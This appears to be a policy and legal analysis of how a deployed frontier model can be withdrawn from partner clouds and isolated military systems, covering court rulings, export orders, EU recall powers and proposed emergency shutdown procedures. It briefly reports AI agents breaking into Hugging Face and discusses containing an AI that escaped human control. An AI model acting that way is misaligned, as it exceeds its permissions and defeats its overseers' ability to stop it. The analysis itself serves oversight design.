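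Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Department, so the post, taken literally, required them to drop Claude altogether and stop renting computers to Anthropic.

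The formal letters that reached Anthropic on March 4 were much narrower. The next day, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. Anthropic had an interest in that reading, so its partners had good reason to ask their own lawyers.

### How the three clouds read the law

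Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude in Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry to everyone except the Department of War. Google kept Claude on its platform, and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and GovCloud. This account comes from The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, which relies on what company spokespeople told CNBC. None of the three companies had issued a public statement, and Microsoft's is the only legal review on record.

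The cloud providers risked losing military contracts if they wrongly judged that they could keep hosting Claude. Trade associations told the court they were unsure whether their members could keep hosting it alongside dozens of other models, even for commercial customers with no defense connection.

The government soon conceded most of the point. At a hearing on March 24, its lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to Judge Rita Lin's order, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The lawyer also told the court that the Department didn't intend to end contracts with companies over their separate business with Anthropic. But the government would not accept a binding order to that effect, so a cautious contractor still had some reason to worry.

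The narrow reading also suited the clouds commercially. Dropping Claude everywhere would have cost them sales and angered customers, and Amazon and Google would have damaged a company they partly own. Excluding the Department cost them much less, since it was already leaving. It is hard to tell how much the clouds' decision was based on the law and how much on money. A cloud whose lawyers thought the legal question was close would probably also have chosen the narrow reading.

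Some government customers cut off their own staff's access, which they could do without waiting for a cloud to withdraw the model. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, announced on the day of the president's post that it was suspending all Anthropic models there. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day.

On March 26, Lin blocked the designation made under one procurement law, along with the president's and Hegseth's directives. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second law. As a result, MeriTalk reported, defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other work.

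The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on September 25. Lawyers at Blank Rome then advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Google and Microsoft evidently saw no need to stop, since both began selling Fable 5.2 about six weeks later. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

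### Could Anthropic switch off the military's copies?

The Department first based its case for the designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and he warned of hidden "backdoors". In a sworn statement on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

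Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, answered under oath. He explained that defense contractors run Claude for the Department on systems such as air-gapped classified clouds, which have no network connection to the outside. On these systems, he swore, Anthropic has "no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model". His account covered the other ways in which a developer might keep control:

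- **Prompts.** Anthropic cannot see what the Department's users ask.
- **Updates.** Anthropic can't patch a running model. It has to train a new one to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Department test each new model before the Department approves it for use.
- **Safeguards.** Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.
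- **Usage rules.** The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

Michael replied on March 24 and did not dispute Ramasamy's account of access. At the hearing that day, the government's lawyer said he was not aware that the Department had any knowledge that Anthropic could update its products without consent. The Department was still auditing to find out whether that risk existed.

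By the summer the government had changed its argument. It told Lin that the danger was a future version of Claude that Anthropic had secretly altered before delivery, and that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to models on national security systems.

Ramasamy's testimony should be discounted somewhat, because his job is to sell Claude to governments and Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Having no way to switch Claude off helped the company in this dispute, but it might benefit from emphasizing how much control it has if it were facing a regulator worried about dangerous models.

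Even so, the testimony is fairly convincing. Ramasamy was specific, and he risked prosecution if he lied. The Department and its contractors ran the machines, so they could look for a remote connection themselves, and the government had a strong reason to present evidence of one if it existed. Instead, it dropped the claim. But no court held a trial on the question or sent an independent expert to inspect the systems, and litigants sometimes leave a point unchallenged because they have a better argument.

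The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way from Lin without finding that Anthropic had a remote switch. At the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and stressed that the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His majority opinion, D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

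The majority described a kind of control that needs no connection to the developer. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks, the model will tend to refuse them on an air-gapped network too, at least until someone retrains it. But the developer has to choose the restriction before delivery, so if Anthropic discovered a fault later, it couldn't use this method to stop the model.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also applied different statutes. The statute Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", a word she thought did not fit a supplier that argued openly about its contract. The D.C. Circuit's statute refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, including to deny or disrupt its use. A remote switch that let a developer stop the military's copy would fit that description more closely than anything the Department found in Claude, so asking for one would give the Department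 a new reason to exclude the developer.

Michael recalled a negotiating meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two restrictions. Anthropic was offering to be flexible about its own rules, but Michael took the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. A clause that let Anthropic recall a dangerous model at short notice would probably meet the same objection.

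### Why an isolated copy is harder to stop

On a commercial cloud, a developer can phone the provider and have an engineer disable a model remotely in several regions. The engineer can't reach an air-gapped system over the network, so someone with a security clearance has to take the request to the people who run it, and they have to make the change on site. The Department would also expect a say in the decision, since its staff may be using the model in an operation.

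| | Claude on Bedrock's commercial service | Claude on the Department's isolated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | AWS | Defense contractors |
| Whether safeguards can block a request | Yes | No, the monitor only records risk scores |
| Who must accept a new version | AWS | Cloud providers and the Department, after tests |
| How an outsider could check that the model has stopped | With an ordinary customer account | Only through someone with access to the isolated system |
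| Who could refuse a stop | AWS | The contractor or the Department |

The last two rows matter most for a developer trying to stop every copy. In June, outsiders could tell when Fable 5 disappeared from Anthropic's API by sending it requests. Nobody outside a classified network could test a model inside it this way. If an isolated system held a copy of a withdrawn model, the developer might never learn whether or when that copy stopped running. The cut-off times from June all come from commercial services, so they can't be used to estimate how long an isolated system would take.

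Some government copies are easier to reach. In June 2025 the government also authorized Claude for unclassified work in Amazon's GovCloud under its cloud security program, and Anthropic could at least ask Amazon to stop those copies. Some copies at private companies may be harder to reach. AWS now lets customers run Claude on installations in their own data centers, which a customer could keep disconnected from AWS.

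Isolation also limits some of the danger. A model without an internet connection can't attack outside computers, and a criminal can't open an account to use it. The model could still give bad advice about a target or sabotage the code it writes for its operators. If the model has faults like these, the military's copy might be the most important one to stop.

Anthropic still has one slow form of pressure, because Claude Gov falls behind newer models and the Department depends on Anthropic for replacements. The officials who recommended the designation mentioned a "necessity to continuously update" the product as part of the risk. If Anthropic withheld the next version, the Department would eventually have a reason to switch suppliers, but the old version would keep working in the meantime.

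The Department's own attempt to stop using Claude gives some idea of how long this takes. On March 5, its chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Department announced it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. That was more than three months after the order, even though the Department's leadership strongly favored leaving and Anthropic offered to help with the transition.

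Most of that time presumably went into finding and testing substitutes, so it's a poor estimate of how long an emergency shutdown would take. Administrators could disable a model in minutes if they were willing to do without it. The Department was not willing, and it continued to use Claude in the US attack on Iran after the ban, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder. An urgent safety request from Anthropic that week would have gone to people relying on the model in a war.

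### Bans on particular customers

Developers more often try to cut off a group of customers than withdraw a whole model. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't use Claude either.

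Enforcing the ownership rule through a partner cloud is harder than withdrawing a model. To withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock, AWS only had to refuse requests for that model. To enforce the rule, someone has to find out who owns each customer, perhaps through several holding companies, and decide what to do when the records are unclear. On Bedrock, Anthropic can check what new customers write on its application form, but it needs AWS's help to find a customer that lies or later changes owners.

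Enforcement could also cost AWS revenue, because a company that loses access to Claude may take its spending on other AWS services elsewhere. A developer could reasonably expect a cloud partner to block customers whose records clearly show a Chinese parent company, but to pursue doubtful cases less vigorously.

OpenAI and Microsoft acted separately in a similar case in 2024. OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from July 9. Microsoft said that its service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure regions outside the country. Some customers whom OpenAI blocked could therefore get the same models from Microsoft.

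This case shows that a restriction on OpenAI's own service did not automatically extend to Azure, even though both companies were selling the same models. But Microsoft was not refusing to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI was enforcing its list of supported countries, Microsoft had separate rights to the models, and OpenAI may have been content for Microsoft to continue.

OpenAI began selling through a second hyperscaler only in late April 2026, so it has had little time to face a withdrawal like Anthropic's. Microsoft's conduct in 2024 is weak evidence of how Microsoft and Amazon would respond together now.

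### Who asks, and what the cloud would lose

The clouds responded differently in March and June partly because they faced different demands. Hegseth's public demand on February 27 was sweeping, and Anthropic opposed it. The formal letters that followed in March were much narrower, and the clouds acted on those. In June, a government order and Anthropic's own request both pointed toward removing the models, and Fable 5 went offline on all three clouds.

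| Case | Who wanted access to end | The developer's position | The clouds' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models in China, 2024 | OpenAI, on its own service | Imposed the ban | Microsoft kept serving eligible customers |
| Claude and the Department of War, February and March 2026 | The defense secretary | Opposed the ban | All three kept Claude for customers outside defense work |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Objected to the order but asked for the stop | Both models became unavailable on all three platforms |

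No developer in these cases asked a reluctant cloud to stop a model purely because of the developer's own safety findings. Judging by the events of March, the cloud's lawyers would probably first ask what the cloud was legally required to do and how narrowly it could comply. Microsoft found a way to exclude one customer and keep the rest. If Anthropic reported that Fable could help people make biological weapons, a cloud might similarly offer to block suspicious accounts and keep the model available to established companies. That would be a reasonable response if the developer could identify the dangerous customers, but it wouldn't help otherwise.

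A cloud provider could have commercial reasons either to stop selling a model or to keep selling it. Amazon sells models that compete with Claude, and one analyst told Roytburg that it "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". A provider in that position might readily drop a rival's model, particularly if its customers switched to one of its own. But Roytburg also reports that more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter came from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon would also lose sales if it dropped Claude while other clouds still offered it. Anthropic would have a better chance of getting Amazon to agree quickly if it could say that Google had already agreed to stop.

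## What laws and company safety policies require

Most existing rules apply to the developer and leave it to persuade its cloud partners to switch off their copies of a dangerous model. The developer would have less persuading to do if the law required clouds to remove the model. The June 2026 order took effect immediately, but the other laws and policies set no deadline in hours for stopping a model.

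### The legal basis of the June order

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual license to export or transfer either model to any foreign destination or foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

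Early accounts disagreed about the legal basis because the letter was secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed to the Commerce Department's power over exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and two later analyses agree on what it cites. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both name these provisions:

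- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018**, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations**, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

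MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes a customer's lawsuit, which also argued that the order went beyond what a third law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, allows. That law is not one of the two grounds Commerce relied on in the letter.

Anthropic had little realistic chance of getting a license. Under section 744.22, as published by BIS, officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement worked much like a ban.

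It is much less certain that the law allowed Commerce to do this. When someone in Canada sends Fable a prompt, the weights stay where they are and only an answer crosses the border. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review adds that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By that logic, Fable's answers are not releases of Fable just because a rival could train its own model on them.

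The government had a plausible reply. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any such answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any known ruling on the question.

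### Did the order bind the clouds?

Commerce apparently bound only Anthropic directly. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS either to inform a company individually or to publish a Federal Register notice that applies to everyone, and BIS chose an individual letter. No similar letter to Amazon, Google or Microsoft is public. Six days after the letter to Anthropic, four members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had sent such letters to other developers, but they did not ask about cloud providers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

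A cloud provider that knew about the letter still had reason to worry, because the export regulations also prohibit a company from helping with an export it knows to be unlawful. Suppose a customer in Tokyo had sent Fable a prompt through Bedrock on June 13. If Anthropic was the exporter, AWS would have been helping with an unlicensed export. If AWS was the exporter, its lawyers could have argued that it needed no license, because Commerce had not informed it of the requirement. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes responsibility for models reached through clouds and resellers as a gray zone. AWS didn't have to find out which company was the exporter, because Anthropic asked it to cut off access for every customer.

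The order fits weights better than prompts and answers, because a company can send weights abroad. Rozenshtein and Reddie both treat the order's application to weights as a minor matter for ordinary users, because they assume the weights stay on Anthropic's servers or at least in the United States. But AWS was running Fable 5 in Stockholm as well as Virginia. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries and passing it on within one. Anthropic would therefore have needed a license to deliver a new copy to Sweden, but a license requirement for future transfers doesn't oblige anyone to delete a copy that arrived three days earlier.

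Commerce both imposed and eased the controls by letter to Anthropic. The first letter easing them included an annex listing the organizations that could use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In its June 30 letter, Commerce withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them. The withdrawal rests on three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these commits a cloud provider to anything or addresses how quickly a partner's copy must stop.

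### The European Union's power to recall a model

Unlike the American export rules, the EU's AI Act includes an explicit power to take a model off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as Claude or GPT. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

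Article 93 sets no deadline, and officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from EU product law, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides, except in urgent cases.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, provides a faster route. It lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find prima facie (on first appearances) that the provider has broken the Act. If Anthropic followed every rule and then discovered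 that Fable could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission might have no infringement to cite. It would then have to use Article 93, which doesn't require a finding of infringement, or rely on Anthropic to act voluntarily.

Both powers apply to the provider, which the European Commission defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Claude's provider is Anthropic. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines count offering a model through a cloud service as placing it on the market, so the Act applies to a model that a developer launches only through Bedrock. But selling the model there doesn't make AWS its provider.

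The Act's "distributor" category, for companies that pass a product along the supply chain, doesn't clearly fit AWS either. The definition reproduced by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers those who make an AI *system* available, and the Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system. GitHub Copilot is a system built on a model, so GitHub has duties of its own. A cloud that offers another company's model through an API seems to fall between the Act's categories. Microsoft's position is a little less clear because it treats OpenAI's models as its own product, but OpenAI developed them and is the more natural provider.

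A Commission request to withdraw Fable would presumably cover the copy on Bedrock, because the power applies to the model and has no exception for copies that partners hold. Anthropic would have to get AWS to withdraw that copy and could be fined if the model stayed on sale, but AWS would face no fine under Article 93 for refusing. The Commission would in effect be relying on the private contract between the two companies.

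It is also unclear what would count as a recall. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to" prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall is any measure aiming to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use. On Bedrock, withdrawal would mean accepting no new customers and recall would mean cutting off existing ones, so an emergency stop needs both. Read literally, the definition of recall would cover a developer's email asking AWS to cut off existing customers, even if AWS never answered. The Commission could close this gap by specifying the result it wants, such as every endpoint refusing requests from European customers.

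Such a recall would cover only the EU. AWS would have to refuse requests based on where the customer is, not just shut down the machines in Stockholm, because Bedrock's global routing may send a request from Madrid to a machine in Virginia. Sorting customers by location is easier than sorting them by nationality but still takes some work. A developer in a hurry might find it simpler to stop the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June.

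### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer than any other American bill to requiring an off switch. Before it began training a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, such as versions adapted to a particular task. The duty covered the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer".

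Claude on Microsoft Foundry would have counted as controlled by Anthropic, since Anthropic operates it there. A copy on Bedrock probably wouldn't have, since AWS controls it in the ordinary sense of the word. But a prosecutor could have argued that Anthropic controls that copy legally if its contract lets it demand removal. The bill didn't define control, so a court would have had to decide whether the Bedrock copy counted.

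The narrower reading would have created a bad incentive, because a developer could have reduced its duty by giving partners copies it could not stop. A developer that kept a way to stop them would have had to make sure it worked.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines running models "under the customer's control" when a customer used enough computing power to train a very large model. This duty would have applied when a developer rented machines from AWS and ran its own model on them. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model, and neither Anthropic nor the bank sending prompts controls it. The Bedrock copy would therefore probably have fallen outside both duties, even though the bill addressed both developers and cloud operators.

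### State laws on the books

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, does not require developers to shut down a model. It applies to developers of the largest models and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer could meet these deadlines while the model was still running on every cloud.

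The law could still support a stop indirectly, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic promised in its framework to remove a dangerous model from all partner clouds within two hours, California could enforce that promise against Anthropic. The developer has little reason to make such a promise, since it would be accepting liability for delays at Amazon or Google.

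New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to remove this ban and bring the law close to California's SB 53. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the law regulates the developer and doesn't require a cloud platform to remove a model.

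### Federal proposals

No federal statute was written for stopping an AI model. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026).

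Three bills or draft bills in Congress would replace this improvised arrangement, but none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published by the newsletter Transformer in early December.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
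- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A regulator's power over a copy on Bedrock depends on whether "block" includes removing a model already on sale and whether the regulator can give orders to a cloud provider. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would keep a dangerous model off every platform at once if the evaluators found the fault in time. It would help less with a fault that appears in the third month after release, when several companies hold copies. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might help with such a fault, even without naming the clouds, because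 a developer that had to pay for damage done by a copy on another company's servers would have a strong reason to negotiate a fast removal clause.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What must stop | How fast | Copies on partner clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Withdrawn June 30; Commerce may reimpose it | Anthropic; clouds at most indirectly | Unlicensed exports and transfers | Immediately | Transfers covered; deletion not required |
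| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enforceable since August 2 | Provider | The model, on the EU market | No fixed deadline | Presumably covered, through the provider |
| EU interim measures | In force since August 10 | Provider | The model, on the EU market | Urgent, no fixed deadline | Presumably covered, through the provider |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer; operators of large clusters | Training, and models the developer controls | "Promptly" | Probably not on Bedrock |
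| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Nothing | Reports within 15 days or 24 hours | Only if the developer's own framework covers them |
| New York RAISE Act | Due January 1, 2027 | Developer | Nothing | Reports within 72 hours | No removal duty |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Proposals | Mainly developers | Models the regulator blocks | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### What the companies have promised

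Company safety policies deal mostly with whether to release a model, and much less with how to take one back.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the most specific promise. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, and interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" it and substitute a less capable one. If the problem was the security of the weights, Anthropic would delete them. For models that needed its third level of safeguards, Anthropic also had to document how they would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different protections, and show that it could fix jailbreaks promptly.

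Together, these passages imply that Anthropic would have had to get a model removed from Bedrock as well as from its own API. But the policy did not explain how, set a time limit or require a rehearsal with AWS. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on published goals and risk reports than on fixed commitments. The older text shows what a developer has been willing to promise, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic must do today.

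OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise concentrates on reviewing the case for a model's safety before deployment. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, came with a plan for regular safety drills to test whether the company could resist commercial pressure. This is the closest any of these companies has come to promising to rehearse a shutdown, but the drills concerned decisions inside OpenAI and would not show how long Microsoft takes to switch off a model on Azure.

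Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, mainly covering models they develop themselves. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above certain danger thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. Amazon's framework covers its own Nova models and is hard to read as a promise to remove Claude from Bedrock when Anthropic asks. The lack of such a promise is the largest gap on this subject, because AWS and Google operate some of the machines that a developer can't reach.

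All five companies have also signed the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are no longer acceptable. This commitment is broader than most of their own policies because it clearly covers models already on sale. The code binds each signatory only for its own models, so Amazon's signature does not cover Claude. It sets no timetable for withdrawing a model and does not require drills with partner clouds.

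### Whether to order the clouds as well

The case for addressing an order to cloud providers is that they run the machines. If AWS had also been sent a letter that same afternoon in June, it would not have had to wait for Anthropic's request, and it would have had a direct legal reason to cut off its customers.

The argument is stronger where the developer is unwilling or unable to help. If Anthropic had defied the order, Commerce would have had to write to the cloud providers anyway, after losing several hours. The same would be true if a developer had gone bankrupt, or if intruders had taken over the accounts it uses to send its requests.

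The developer is better placed than a cloud provider to challenge a mistaken order, because it knows the model best and has the strongest reason to object. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the exploit. AWS might not have done so, and Amazon had reported the problem. An order served only on a cloud provider could remove a model before its developer could respond, and could let a provider with competing models benefit from its own complaint. Serving the order on the developer and the cloud providers together would avoid most of these problems.

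Other critics object to the power itself, whoever receives the letter. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies every time a vulnerability turns up, since all software has vulnerabilities. The answer depends on the standard officials apply, and Hoefer (2026) contrasts two in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under the first, the government could act only when a model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do, which would make orders rare. Under the second, it could act whenever a model has a dangerous capability, even if rival models have it too, which could justify an order against almost any leading model. Hoefer sees a real argument for the broader standard, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But it is a poor basis for stopping one company's model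 on every cloud while others with the same capability stay on sale, since an attacker can switch to one of those.

Much of the harm from a stop falls on customers. Legion LegalTech had built its platform around Fable 5, and Commerce imposed and lifted the controls without notice to businesses like it, according to Spencer Fane, which now advises companies to write contracts that cover sudden withdrawals by government order. Other customers may leave closed models altogether. Patience (2026) argues in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that the episode strengthens the case for open-weight models, which the government cannot recall once customers have copies. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers toward foreign alternatives. If officials often ordered stops,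 more people could therefore end up using models that are beyond anyone's control to withdraw.

The fear of political misuse comes from the relationship between Anthropic and the administration. The think tank CEPA objects that the government used a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries against a company it was already facing in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Kessler testified that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a kill switch against Europe.

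The officials' motives are hard to establish, but no one disputes that the procedure was weak. Kessler confirmed that other departments did not have to sign off on the letter. Commerce published no criteria for imposing the controls. Its final letter set no criteria for reimposing them and provided for no hearing or appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set real standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against favoritism.

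Naming the cloud providers in an order would add fairly little to the government's power, because Commerce has already taken a model off every platform with one letter to its developer. It would mainly save time, and it would also prevent the developer from holding out. A developer's ability to hold out for a few hours is now one of the few checks on a mistaken or vindictive order, so Congress would do better to settle the standards and the right of appeal before it removes that check.

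## Proposed designs for a stop that works on every cloud

A government can order a model shut down, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, engineers at AWS and Google still have to carry out the order. A developer could make a shutdown more dependable in three ways. It could agree on an emergency procedure with each cloud. It could give the cloud encrypted weights that run only while the developer keeps renewing a permission, which is called a key lease. Or it could combine the lease with hardware that shields the weights from the cloud's own staff. Each option relies less on the cloud's cooperation than the one before. There is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI uses a key lease on any partner cloud.

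### An agreed emergency procedure

The idea goes back at least to *Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It describes restrictions a developer can place on a model after release, such as blocking single users, limiting the number of requests or shutting the model down entirely. It also recommends that developers require any partner with access to the weights to comply with these restrictions. Developers, regulators and cloud companies would share a playbook covering who has which information, who may act and when each must inform the others.

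The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for attacks such as poisoned training data and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). It uses CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that software can help carry out. A cloud could write a playbook for recalling a partner's model in the same format, so that an engineer would only have to approve the steps. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for containing an AI system that has escaped human control, but finds very little research on what to do after such an escape.

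As an illustration, a procedure between Anthropic and AWS could work like this:

1. Two Anthropic employees approve a revocation request that names the model and all its identifiers. They sign it with a secret digital key, and AWS checks the signature with a matching public key. The request contains a serial number and a time, so an attacker can't reuse an old one.
2. The AWS engineer on call confirms the request by phoning a number that the companies exchanged in advance.
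3. AWS refuses all new requests for the model within 30 minutes and ends running sessions within an hour.
4. AWS sends back a signed list of every region and endpoint, with the time at which each one stopped. Anthropic checks the list by sending test requests from ordinary customer accounts.
5. If AWS thinks the stop was a mistake, it argues the point afterwards.

The last step would probably save the most time. OpenAI adopted a similar default for its own agents after some of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when a monitor raises an alarm, OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a cloud applied the same rule to a partner's request, an engineer who was unsure would stop the model rather than leave it running while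 managers discussed it.

The engineer also needs the authority to act alone. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. The security team works out what is happening by 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and the team leader shuts the model down without further approval. On a partner cloud, the developer and the cloud would each need someone on duty with that authority.

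Even 30 minutes can be too long. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A procedure that depends on people reading messages and making phone calls is too slow for a failure of that kind.

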